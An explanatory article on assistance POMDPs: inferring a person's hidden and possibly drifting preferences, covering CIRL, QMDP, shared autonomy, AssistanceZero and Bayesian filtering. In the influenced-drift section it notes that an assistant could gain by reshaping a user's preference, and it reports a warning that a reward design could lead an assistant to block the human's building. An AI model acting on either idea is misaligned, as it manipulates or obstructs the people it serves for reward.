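# Assisting a person whose hidden preferences change: POMDP models of drift, inference and influence

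## The model: an assistant, a person and a preference that can move

An assistant often has to act for a person who has not said what they want, and perhaps could not fully say it. For example, a robot arm may carry a mug past someone at a table, or a guide may walk a pedestrian towards a destination the pedestrian has not named. Researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics model such situations by treating the person's preference as a hidden quantity, written θ, which the assistant must infer from the person's behaviour while helping. In most of these models θ is fixed, but in a smaller number θ can change, because people's preferences sometimes change within a task or over years, and occasionally because of the help itself.

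*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the mathematics of assistance to the hidden-goal decision processes that Fern and colleagues proposed in 2014 and to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a two-player game from 2016. Both rest on an older theory of decisions under uncertainty, which is easier to follow with a small example.

### A user who wants tea or coffee

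Each morning a user wants either tea or coffee. Overnight, this preference switches to the other drink with probability h = 0.1. In the morning the user makes a gesture, such as a glance at the kettle or the coffee pot, which matches the preference with probability 0.8 and otherwise points to the other drink. The assistant then serves tea, coffee or nothing. The right drink scores +1, the wrong one −1 and nothing 0. The assistant starts by giving tea and coffee equal probability. It sees only the gestures, not the score, because a score of +1 would reveal the preference.

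### States, observations and beliefs

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of acting step by step in a world with chance in it. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition distribution T(s' | s, a) for the next state s', a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. A policy π assigns an action to each state, and the best policy maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards:

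E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ]

The usual way to find it runs through two quantities. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, and V(s) is the value of the best action available:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ_s' T(s' | s, a) V(s'),  V(s) = max_a Q(s, a)

If the assistant could observe whether the user currently prefers tea or coffee, the problem would be a trivial MDP with two states. The assistant would serve whichever drink the user preferred at the time.

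A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) takes the state out of sight. The decision-maker receives an observation o instead, with probability O(o | s), and has to work from a belief b, a probability distribution over the possible states. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the belief in recursive form. In slightly simplified notation:

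b'(s') ∝ O(o | s') · Σ_s T(s' | s, a) · b(s)

The sum carries the old belief forward through any change in the world. The factor in front then reweights each state by how likely it makes the new observation, and the sign ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that they add up to 1. A classic theorem shows that the assistant can act optimally using only its current belief, so it can discard its records of old gestures after each update. Computing an optimal policy is hard, however. Standard methods solve an MDP in time polynomial in its size, but solving a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, and no polynomial-time method is known for problems in that class. The number of contingency plans ("if I see this, do that, and then...") grows exponentially with how far ahead the planner looks.

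### What behaviour reveals about a wish

For the assistant, the person's actions are the observations. They carry information only through an observation model, an assumed probability of each action given θ and the situation. The usual choice is the Boltzmann-rational human:

P(a_H | s, θ) ∝ exp( β · Q_θ(s, a_H) )

Here a_H is the person's action and Q_θ is its value according to the person's own preferences. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. When two options differ in value by Δ, the odds of picking the better one are exp(βΔ) to 1. The tea drinker's gesture has odds of four to one, which matches a Boltzmann-rational person with βΔ = ln 4, about 1.39.

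Assuming too high a β can make learning worse. Hadfield-Menell simulated a robot learning a navigation task from a human demonstrator who was trying to teach it, and varied the β that the robot assumed for the human. The robot's regret, meaning how much worse it did than a robot that knew the true θ, was lowest at an intermediate β. With β near zero, the robot learned nothing from the demonstrations. With β very large, many different preferences led to exactly the same predicted path, so the teacher could not show the robot which one was correct.

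With enough data an assistant can learn how the physical world behaves, but Hadfield-Menell points out that no amount of data identifies a person's goal without some assumption about how goals produce behaviour. The observation model supplies that assumption. A user who always glances at the kettle may love tea, or may love coffee and tend to glance at the drink they like less. Only the 0.8 in the example, which the modeller chose, rules out the second reading.

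### The assistance POMDP

An assistance POMDP combines these parts. Piece by piece, it contains:

- a world state s, which both parties see (the kitchen, or the position of a robot arm), and a preference parameter θ, which only the person sees, so that the full state is the pair (s, θ);
- an action a_H for the person and an action a for the assistant, both of which may change the world through T(s' | s, a_H, a);
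- a transition for the preference, P(θ' | θ, s, a);
- an observation model P(a_H | s, a, θ), often of the Boltzmann form;
- a reward R_θ(s, a_H, a), in which the same event can score differently under different values of θ;
- a starting distribution over (s, θ), and a discount factor γ.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance of everything that can happen in one step:

P(s', θ', a_H | s, θ, a) = P(a_H | s, a, θ) · T(s' | s, a_H, a) · P(θ' | θ, s, a)

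Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) write the same product for a fixed preference in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The last factor in their product is 1 if θ' equals θ and 0 otherwise. Letting preferences change requires replacing only that factor.

θ represents different things in different papers. For Laidlaw and colleagues it is the complete plan of a house in the building game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible plans, too many to list a probability for each. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses a short list of weights. A robot arm carries a cup of coffee near a seated person, and θ sets how much that person cares about features of the motion such as keeping the cup upright or staying close to the table. When the arm goes wrong, the person pushes it. The push gives evidence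 about θ, physically moves the arm, and lowers the reward, which includes a penalty for human effort. The person's pushes follow a Boltzmann rule, computed as if the robot will act perfectly on the true θ from the next moment on. Older controllers that treat a push as a disturbance fit into the same POMDP, with a uniform observation model. Every push is then equally likely under every θ, so the belief never changes and the arm returns to its old path as soon as the person lets go.

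### A two-player game and its reduction

An assistance POMDP treats the person as part of the environment, with habits that do not respond to what the assistant is planning, so it does not model the person teaching the assistant. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the person a second player. Plain inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming the person behaves optimally as if nobody were watching. In the cooperative version (CIRL), both players see the world state and each other's actions, but only the human sees θ, and both receive the same reward R_θ. The human therefore gains whenever the robot understands θ better, and may give up a little reward now to teach it.

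Their example is a small office-supplies business in which a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two items of any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so that staples are slightly better. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human acting alone makes staples. A robot that takes this to mean the human prefers staples makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02, and the robot's output is worth 4.1 more. The best human strategy is to demonstrate the even mix for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92. Teaching also helped in simulations of a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn preferences. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation reports that when the human taught instead of merely performing well, the robot's regret fell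 from 11.3 to 0.2 for preferences with three features, and from 16.1 to 4.3 for preferences with ten.

Games in which two cooperating players hold private information are in general much harder than POMDPs. Each player has to track what the other may have seen and what the other believes, and the known algorithms take doubly exponential time. CIRL avoids this difficulty because only θ is private. The reduction to a POMDP uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see, and so does not know θ. At every step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a decision rule, which is a table with one action for each possible θ: "if you want soup, prepare tomatoes; if you want a sandwich, prepare bread." The human takes the action listed for the true θ. Everyone sees that action, and the coordinator uses it to update its belief about θ.

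The coordinator is a single decision-maker with a hidden state, so its problem is a POMDP. It has only |S| · |Θ| hidden states, the number of world states times the number of possible preferences. Any pair of strategies in the game has a matching coordinator policy that earns the same total reward, and the players can carry out any coordinator policy by working out its instructions for themselves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot uses only the world state and its belief, and the human uses those and θ.

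The difficulty is now the size of the action set. With |A_H| human actions there are |A_H|^|Θ| possible tables, and the coordinator must pair each of them with a robot action. Two cooks with four possible actions each and two candidate recipes give 16 tables and 64 joint choices, while ten candidate recipes give more than four million joint choices. Malik and colleagues avoid this growth by using the fact that the human knows the full state. Once a planner has worked out the robot's later responses, it can compute the human's best reply directly instead of searching through tables, so the action set contains only the robot's own actions. The method also works for a Boltzmann-rational human instead of a perfectly rational one, provided that the human's choices depend on values that take the robot's future behaviour into account.

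An optimal pair of strategies is still hard to use with a real person, because the coordinator stands for an agreement that the two players reach before the human learns θ, and no designer can program the human's half of it. Hadfield-Menell shows that two strategies can each be the best reply to the other and still do worse than another pair. He also shows that equally good conventions can attach opposite meanings to the same behaviour, so a robot following one would do badly with a human following the other. A more modest approach fixes a model of the human and looks for the assistant's best response to it. Laidlaw and colleagues, crediting a 2020 result by Shah and colleagues, note that this is again a POMDP, which they call an "assistance POMDP". This version also accommodates a changing preference most easily, because the transition of θ is just another factor to specify, whereas the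 definition of CIRL requires "static reward parameters".

### Fixed, independent and influenced

**A fixed preference** has P(θ' | θ, s, a) = 1 when θ' = θ. The assistant is uncertain only about the initial value of θ, so a gesture from last month counts as much as one from this morning. Its problem is to learn θ while helping. This formulation is still common. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, draws θ once from the starting distribution and has the robot update its belief after each human action. Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the length of the task. The tea drinker's wish is fixed for the length of a breakfast. Losey and colleagues hold θ constant while the arm carries one cup, but note that people's objectives can change "from task-to-task and even day-to-day".

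Under **independent drift**, P(θ' | θ, s, a) = P(θ' | θ). The preference can change, but nothing the assistant does affects the probability of a change. The tea-and-coffee example is of this kind, with h as its switching rate. Evidence becomes less informative as it ages, so the assistant can never learn the preference once and for all, and a surprising gesture could be a slip or a change of mind. The belief formula already accounts for this by summing over earlier states. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a more extreme version, in which the preference may differ in every round and need not follow any probability law. The whole sequence is fixed before the game begins, so the assistant cannot influence it.

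An assistant can steer a person's behaviour without changing their preference. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), a study of robots whose human partners may switch goals mid-task, gives the example of a guide robot that leads a pedestrian towards intersections where the choice of turn will reveal information about their destination. The robot affects where the pedestrian walks and what it learns from that, but it doesn't change the destination.

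If θ responds to the world state and the assistant can change the world state, the assistant can influence θ indirectly. For example, an assistant that decides what the kitchen stocks may shape a user's tastes without ever urging them to choose a particular drink. Some apparent drift disappears when the state is described more fully. A user who wants tea on cold days and coffee on warm ones follows one unchanging rule, but their preference seems to drift if s omits the temperature.

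In **influenced drift**, the probability of the next preference, P(θ' | θ, s, a), depends on the assistant's action. For example, serving coffee today might make the user more likely to want coffee tomorrow. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses one joint transition for the world and the preference, T(s', θ' | s, θ, a), in a model it calls a dynamic-reward MDP. In that model, θ is a cognitive state that includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what happens. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes a closely related model in which the person's memory changes. The assistant chooses which past observation to remind the person of, which changes the person's cognitive state, and must track that state without seeing it. The record of what the person remembers can keep growing,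 which makes the space of possible beliefs very large for standard solvers.

Under independent drift, the assistant can gain by satisfying the person's current preference or by learning more about it. When it can influence the preference, it can also gain by changing it into one that is easier to satisfy. Influence makes the score ambiguous too, because a planner needs a rule for which θ to use in scoring each step. The simplest rule, called real-time reward, uses the θ that the person has at that step. The transition probabilities give no reason to prefer this rule to scoring every step by the person's initial preference. Carroll and colleagues observe that including θ in the state, as an assistance POMDP does, leaves this choice open.

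## Planning help when the hidden goal stays fixed

Even when θ never changes, an assistant has to start helping before it knows what θ is. *MindZero* tests helpers that must infer a builder's goal at every step. A helper that waits for certainty has little left to do, while one that commits early to the wrong goal incurs a large penalty when it has to reverse course (*MindZero* (2026)). An optimal policy would balance these risks exactly, but computing one is usually infeasible, so researchers have looked for approximations that come as close to optimal as possible.

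### Hidden-goal MDPs

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defines a hidden-goal MDP, an early form of the assistance POMDP in which θ is a fixed goal. At the start of each episode, the person picks a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, from a finite list and keeps it until the episode ends. The person and the assistant then take turns, and the assistant may use its turn to do nothing. The person's policy need not be good.

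A hidden-goal MDP is therefore a set of ordinary MDPs, one for each goal. The assistant is in one of them but cannot see which. If it knew, it could use standard methods to choose its actions.

In the worst case, planning help for a person with a fixed hidden goal is no easier than solving a general POMDP, even though the goal is the only hidden quantity and it never changes. Fern and colleagues prove that deciding whether any assistant policy can reach a given expected reward within a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a deterministic outcome. The person's choices can still be random, which is enough to make the problem hard.

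Their proof turns a logical formula into an assistance problem. The formula has the form "for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that for every x₃ ... all of these clauses are true". Each clause becomes a possible goal, and the person secretly picks one at random. The person sets the "for every" variables by tossing coins, and the assistant sets the "there is" variables in reply. At the end the assistant earns 1 if the secret clause is true and 0 otherwise. It can average 1 only if its replies make every clause true however the coins land, which is possible exactly when the formula is true. A fast method for planning optimal help would therefore also quickly decide whether such formulas are true, which is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

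The coin tosses in this construction say nothing about the goal until it is too late to use the information. Fern and colleagues call such cases "pathological", since people who are pursuing a goal usually reveal it by what they do. (Hardness also appears when the two parties interact repeatedly, as *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* shows.)

### When wrong help costs nothing

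Fern and colleagues therefore define a narrower model, the helper-action MDP. Every action of the person has a matching helper action, such as opening a door just before the person walks through it. If the person considers the action good, they take it and the assistant earns a bonus of 1. Otherwise, the person carries on as they would have done, without penalty to either. The model also assumes the person is competent when working alone.

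Optimal planning with a fixed goal is still PSPACE-complete if the world itself behaves randomly, but a simple rule comes close to optimal. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the person has done. At each step, it offers the help that suits the goals on the list with the highest combined starting probability. The rule is myopic, meaning it ignores everything after the next step.

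Each wrong offer removes at least half of the probability on the list. Suppose the offer suited at least half of it. When the person declines, all of those goals drop out, and at most half is left. Suppose instead that the offer suited less than half. The action that the person actually took cannot suit more than the offer did, because the rule would then have offered help with that action, so again less than half is left. After n wrong offers, at most 2^(−n) of the starting probability remains. The true goal is always on the list, which gives

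n ≤ log₂(1 / P(θ))

Averaged over goals, the right-hand side is the entropy of the starting distribution, which measures the assistant's initial uncertainty. With eight equally likely destinations, the entropy is 3, so the assistant makes at most three wrong offers, however long the route. Fern and colleagues also construct a case in which every policy makes at least (log₂ n)/2 wrong offers on average, where n is the number of goals. For eight destinations, that is 1.5. In such a case, planning further ahead can't do much better than the myopic rule.

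### Trials with people

For their experiments Fern and colleagues used a related rule that also works when wrong help has a cost. It scores each action by its average value over the goals, weighted by the belief:

Q(b, s, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) · Q_θ(s, a)

Here Q_θ(s, a) is the value action a would have if the assistant knew the goal was θ. The rule is called QMDP because it averages the Q-values of the fully observed MDPs.

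Twelve computer science graduate students tried the assistant in two simple games. In the first, they fetched wood, food or gold from a grid of 49 cells and had to open a door for each move, while the assistant tried to open the right door in advance. Two versions of the rule cut the number of actions by 55% and 51%, compared with the shortest unassisted route. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%. An assistant that knew the goal could have saved at most 78%, because the person always had to open the first door.

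In the second game the students cooked one of eight recipes, and the assistant could fetch, mix and heat. The savings were 64% and 54%. The less successful version tended to wait until one recipe was far more probable than the rest.

Fern and colleagues also added a search several steps ahead, using simulated users whose behaviour they had learned from the students. In the door game, search raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but choosing an action took 2.6 seconds instead of 0.03. In the kitchen, it made no significant difference. The test favoured search, because the planner had an exact model of the simulated user, yet most of the benefit was still there without search.

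A third test replayed 810 logged requests to open or save files, again with a simulated user. An existing tool that suggested folders required an average of 1.37 clicks per request. The new assistant, which revised its suggestions after each click and considered all 226 folders, required 1.23.

### Moving towards several goals at once

Someone steering a robot arm with a joystick has a goal that the arm's controller cannot see, such as which cup to pick up. The usual approach is to predict the goal and help only once the prediction is confident. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, apply QMDP instead, under its other name of hindsight optimisation, so that help can start at once. They work with costs, where lower is better. At each step the following happens:

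1. The person moves the joystick, giving an input u.
2. The robot updates its belief, b'(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(u | x, θ), where x is the position of the arm. The observation model is of the Boltzmann kind, so an input that makes efficient progress towards a goal raises that goal's probability.
3. For every goal, the robot works out the cost-to-go of each possible movement, meaning the total cost from there to the end if that goal were the true one.
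4. The robot averages these costs using the belief, and moves the arm in the direction that lowers the average fastest.

In the second step, the robot uses only the joystick input as evidence of which cup the person wants. If it also used the arm's motion, it would treat its own help towards the most likely cup as evidence that the person wanted that cup, and would become more confident because of its own actions.

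If the hand is midway between two objects, the pulls toward them cancel and the robot adds no help until the person favors one. If both objects lie ahead, the arm moves forward even when the robot considers them equally likely goals, because doing so brings it closer to both.

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, compared this averaging method with a predict-then-act controller that blends in help as its confidence grows. Ten people with experience in robotics used the robot to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with the averaging method (p = 0.006) and used the joystick less (p = 0.021). But they felt more in control with the blending method and tended to prefer it, though the preference was not statistically significant. One participant disliked feeling that the averaging robot "has a mind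 of its own".

The feeding test was harder. The researchers recruited 23 people to line up a fork above one of three bites of food using a joystick. The joystick could control only two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time. The predict-then-act method took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold, and provided help only 31% of the time. By then people had already done the hard part, turning the fork to point downwards. That part is the same for every bite, so the averaging method could help with it immediately. The averaging method was faster than both blending and unassisted control (p < 0.001 for each). People also succeeded more often with it, although the margin over blending was barely significant (p = 0.0498). Blending was not significantly faster than unassisted control. This time people ranked the averaging method above blending.

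The study also included a fully autonomous robot that chose a bite for itself. It was the fastest, but on average people ranked it below unassisted control, and one complained that it ignored the marshmallow they wanted. The averaging method had trouble when the camera's estimate of a bite's position was slightly off. The robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to correct it, because its belief covered which bite the person wanted but not where the bites were.

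In another experiment, 28 people tied ribbons around boxes while a robot stamped the tops. The averaging method reduced collision time and idling compared with a predict-then-act planner. Total completion times were mixed, because the predict-then-act planner could use better motion-planning software once it had settled on a box.

### Why QMDP never acts in order to learn

QMDP is optimistic about what the assistant will know. For rewards, its estimate of the value of a belief and the true value are

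V_QMDP(b) = Σ_θ b(θ) · max_π V_π(θ)

V*(b) = max_π Σ_θ b(θ) · V_π(θ)

where V_π(θ) is the value of following policy π when the goal is θ. The true value allows one policy, which has to serve under every goal that the assistant cannot yet tell apart. QMDP picks the best policy separately for each goal, which is possible only if the assistant finds out the goal before it has to choose. Applied to the next step, this amounts to assuming that all uncertainty will end after the present action, whatever that action is. An action that really does reveal the goal then gets no credit for it.

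QMDP can fail badly in the tea drinker example. Suppose the user wants the same drink all morning, tea and coffee are equally likely, and the user is out of sight, so the assistant sees no gestures. The assistant can serve a drink, ask and get a truthful answer, or wait a minute. Asking subtracts 0.1 from its reward and waiting subtracts 0.05. Serving now is worth 0 on average. QMDP values asking at 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and waiting at 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, because it assumes the preference will be known a minute later in either case. So the assistant waits. A minute later nothing has changed, so it waits again, and it never serves the drink. The best policy is to ask, which has a true value of 0.9.

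Javdani and colleagues accept this limitation because a person at a joystick keeps supplying information without being asked. To gather information deliberately, their robot would have to steer the arm to where the person's commands for different goals differ most, and they cite evidence that people find this frustrating. Their argument is a good one for joysticks, but it does not apply to an assistant that observes little of the person's behavior unless it asks.

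The optimistic assumption is true in some tasks. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* extends QMDP to two players and identifies a class of games in which the human's next action can always reveal the goal, provided that the robot reads it as a deliberate signal. In the same games, a robot that assumes the human is working alone can get stuck on the wrong goal. In one example, the two players build one of two block shapes. For shape A, the only good next move is to place a block at the side, while for shape B, the side and the top are equally good. If the robot starts with probability 1/4 on A and sees a block go to the side, its belief in A rises only to 0.4, even if it assumes the human is perfectly rational. It then builds B, and the human can no longer stop it.

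### Planning with the person's reply built in

A Bellman update computes the value of acting now from the values one step later. The modified update of Malik and colleagues keeps the uncertainty that QMDP assumes away, and it works on conditional plans. A plan σ consists of a robot action a to take now and, for each possible human action a_H, a further plan σ(a_H) to follow next. For each plan, the planner stores a value α_σ(s, θ) for every combination of world state s and preference θ.

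The planner works backwards from the last step, so when it evaluates σ it already has the values of all the later plans. To a human who knows θ, each action is then worth

Q_H(s, θ, a_H) = Σ_s' T(s' | s, a_H, a) · α_σ(a_H)(s', θ)

A rational human takes the action with the highest value, which gives

α_σ(s, θ) = R_θ(s) + γ · max_{a_H} Q_H(s, θ, a_H)

For a Boltzmann-rational human, an average over a_H, weighted by the Boltzmann probabilities, replaces the maximum. At the end, the robot picks the plan with the highest average α_σ under its belief. The plan may depend only on what the human has done, so the value of a robot action includes the benefit of any informative reply it prompts.

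Malik and colleagues tested the update on a cooking game in which the robot does not know the recipe. With two ingredients and three possible recipes, standard value iteration took 395 seconds and the modified version took 0.11 seconds. The standard method ran out of memory with four recipes, but the modified version took 0.31 seconds with six. Combined with approximate solvers, the update handled a game with about 10^10 states.

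The solutions contained signals that nobody had programmed. A human who wanted soup made tomatoes, while one who wanted a sandwich did nothing for a turn, which would be a wasted move for a cook working alone. The robot could then tell at once which recipe the human wanted. In a game with four recipes, pairs made the right dish more than 90% of the time when the simulated human signalled in this way. The figure was about 70% when the human cooked as if alone, and about 40% when the human also made random errors. The size of the gain with real people depends on whether they signal, and Malik and colleagues' only evidence from real people was a small pilot study with encouraging results.

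### AssistanceZero

All of these planners need a list of goals short enough to go through one by one. In the Minecraft task of Laidlaw and colleagues, the goal is one of more than 10^400 possible houses, which is far too many. A correct block earns +1 and an incorrect one −1, whoever places it.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy by trial and error. The assistant built almost nothing. Most of its blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to stop placing them before it learned to guess which house the human was building. Even with extra engineering, it built only 7% of the house. One change was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks, which the researchers warn could encourage an assistant to keep the human from building.

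AssistanceZero separates guessing from acting. It adapts AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by combining a neural network with tree search. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and can tell who has won. An assistant knows neither the reward nor what the human will do next, as both depend on θ. So the network has four outputs, all computed from the history so far:

- a probability for each assistant action;
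- an estimate of the total future reward;
- a prediction of θ, in the form of probabilities for the type of block at each location;
- a prediction of the human's next action.

The search uses the last two to simulate the results of each possible action. In training, the network learns to predict the true house and the human's actual moves, and to imitate the choices the search makes.

With a simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the human's actions from 200 to 158. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the network had already learned what it could from the search.

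The choice of simulated human also matters, because the assistant learns to help the one it trains with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 episodes and compared eight models of their behaviour. Models that only maximised reward predicted people's actions badly and built much faster than people do. The best assistants trained with models that combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. When one of these models acted as the human, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house, while an assistant fine-tuned to imitate an expert human helper built 3%.

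Human participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero handled corrections. After a person broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the others of the same kind.

Laidlaw and colleagues proposed language-model assistants as the next step. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) took that step with a different kind of planner in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They argue that the solvers of Malik and of Laidlaw cannot handle goals expressed in ordinary language. Their system, REVOIR, uses a language model to write a few guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and asks only if the expected improvement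 in its later action outweighs the burden of asking. This one-step look-ahead gives it a reason to ask questions, which QMDP lacks. On a household planning benchmark, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of user preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Another language model simulated the users, so REVOIR does not yet have human ratings like those for AssistanceZero.

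### What a fixed goal buys

In all of this work the goal stays the same for as long as the model runs, so old evidence counts as much as new. If the tea drinker never changes their mind, each glance at the kettle multiplies the odds on tea by four and each glance at the coffee pot divides them by four. After 20 glances, 16 of them at the kettle, the odds are 4^12 to 1, or about 17 million to 1. If the preference instead had a 10% chance of switching every night, the assistant could never start a morning more than 90% sure. Even with a fixed goal, the assistant's belief settles on the truth only if different goals lead to different behaviour. When two recipes begin with the same ingredient, the assistant can't tell them apart until the cook reaches for something else.

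The guarantee for helper-action MDPs depends on the same assumption. Each wrong offer halves the remaining possibilities only because a goal that has been ruled out stays ruled out. If people could return to a goal they had abandoned, the number of wrong offers could keep growing with the length of the episode.

Planning also takes less computation when the goal is fixed. QMDP can solve a separate MDP for each goal, often before the assistant meets anyone, and then just average the results. Javdani and colleagues could do this 50 times a second on a moving arm. If goals could change, the value of reaching for the cup would depend on the chance that the person will soon want the canteen, and the separate problems would become a single larger one. AssistanceZero has no explicit list of MDPs, but it trained only on episodes with one house from start to finish, so it was not trained to discount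 old clues.

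## Tracking a preference that moves

To track a changing preference, the assistant needs a filter, a procedure that keeps a belief about a hidden, changing quantity up to date. Many systems still lack one. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, infers which of two trips a passenger preferred from their emotional responses. It assumes the preference stays fixed during each experiment, and notes that handling a changing one would require either modeling the change or giving less weight to older comparisons.

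### Predict, then update

The filter applies the POMDP belief formula in two steps. If b_{t−1} is the assistant's belief after yesterday's gesture, the first step works out what the preference may have become overnight:

b⁻_t(θ') = Σ_θ P(θ' | θ) · b_{t−1}(θ)

This is the prediction step. When the person acts, the update step applies Bayes' rule to the predicted belief:

b_t(θ') = P(a_H | s, θ') · b⁻_t(θ') / Σ_θ P(a_H | s, θ) · b⁻_t(θ)

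This is exact if today's preference depends on the past only through yesterday's preference, and the person's action today depends only on today's preference and situation. If the assistant influences the preference, P(θ' | θ, s, a) replaces P(θ' | θ), and the rest stays the same because the assistant knows what it did.

In the tea-and-coffee example, let p be the probability that the user wants coffee. The preference switches overnight with probability 0.1, so the prediction step is

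p⁻ = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

and a gesture towards the coffee pot then gives

p = 0.8p⁻ / (0.8p⁻ + 0.2(1 − p⁻))

The assistant starts with a probability of 0.50 that the person prefers coffee. One coffee gesture raises this to 0.80. By the next morning it has fallen to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.80 = 0.74, because the preference may have changed overnight. A second coffee gesture raises it to 0.592/0.644, or 0.92. If the preference were fixed, the same two gestures would have raised it to 0.94.

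The prediction step moves the belief a fifth of the way toward 0.5 every night. If the user goes away for a week after the second gesture, the assistant's belief in coffee drops from 0.92 to 0.59, although it has seen no evidence for tea.

### Why the belief has a ceiling

Suppose the user gestures towards the coffee pot every morning, for ever. At first each gesture adds more confidence than the following night removes, but the gains shrink as the belief rises, and eventually the two balance. To find the balance point, substitute the update into the prediction step and require p⁻ to be the same on successive mornings:

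p⁻ = 0.1 + 0.8 · 4p⁻ / (3p⁻ + 1)

This rearranges to 3(p⁻)² − 2.5p⁻ − 0.1 = 0, whose positive solution is about 0.8716. The update turns 0.8716 into about 0.9645. Starting from 0.50, the belief climbs towards these values but stays below 0.872 before each new gesture and below 0.965 after it, however long the run of coffee gestures.

The morning ceiling is below the 0.9 that the switching rate alone would allow, because the gestures are unreliable and so the assistant is never certain of the preference the night before.

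### Confidently wrong after a switch

A filter that assumes a fixed preference has no prediction step, so nothing limits how confident it can become. Suppose the user wants coffee for 100 mornings and gestures correctly on 80 of them. With 60 more coffee gestures than tea gestures, the odds on coffee reach 4^60 to 1, or about 10^36 to 1. The user then changes to tea for good. Every ten mornings now bring, on average, eight tea gestures and two coffee gestures, so the filter needs about another 100 mornings to return to even odds, as long as it took to learn the old preference. For nearly all of that time, the assistant serves the wrong drink because the filter assigns it a probability close to 1. After 90 mornings, the odds on coffee are still about 4,000 to 1.

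*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a system that chooses between the replies of different language models. Such systems often keep a record of how much data they have seen about each feature of a reply, and try unfamiliar options less as the record grows. Because the record never shrinks, the system does not return to exploring when a preference changes. After the researchers changed some users' preferences, the errors on helpfulness, factuality and fluency were largest for the users who cared most about those qualities, which the model had learned well before the change. Models that stopped learning before the change scored 0.480, worse than choosing replies at random (0.537).

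### Assuming the wrong switching rate

A filter with a prediction step can still go wrong if it assumes the wrong switching rate. The table shows how the tea-and-coffee filter behaves under different assumed rates when a user who has gestured towards coffee for a long time starts to gesture towards tea every morning.

| Assumed switching rate | Highest belief before a gesture | Highest belief after a gesture | Tea gestures in a row before the assistant serves tea |
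|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9987 | 0.9997 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.872 | 0.964 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.568 | 0.840 | 1 |

If the assistant assumes too low a rate, it is slow to follow a real change, and if it assumes too high a rate, it reacts to noise. Above an assumed rate of 0.16, the morning belief can never reach 0.8, so the assistant always serves whatever the latest gesture points to, regardless of earlier gestures. A user who still wants coffee gestures wrongly one morning in five and gets tea on those mornings. With the correct rate of 0.1 and a long run of coffee gestures behind it, the assistant makes this mistake only after two wrong gestures in a row, which has a 4% chance of happening on any given pair of mornings.

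In *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019) used simulations to measure how much worse a filter performs when it assumes the wrong rate of change. They study how animals and people learn in a changing world, but the model is the same as for a drifting preference. At each step, a hidden value has a fixed probability of jumping to a new value and otherwise stays constant. They tuned several filters for one rate of change and tested them at others. When observations were precise and the filters were tuned for a change every 250 steps, all of them did much worse once changes came more often than that. When observations were very noisy, the best filters did only slightly worse with the same mismatch, because a single observation reveals so little that even a perfectly tuned filter can't follow a change quickly.

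Sometimes no single drift rate is best for every purpose. *BECON* (2026) trains controllers for simulated robots whose preferences between objectives drift, and compares drift rates from 0.05 to 0.40. For one running robot, a rate of 0.20 gave the best overall set of trade-offs, and 0.40 gave the best adaptation during use. But the choice mattered little in this system, since the trade-off score varied by only about 2% across the range.

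### The Kalman filter

Many preferences are matters of degree, such as how strong the user likes their coffee. If θ is a number and all the randomness follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, the belief is also Gaussian, and the filter only has to store its mean and variance. This is the Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking aircraft and steering robots.

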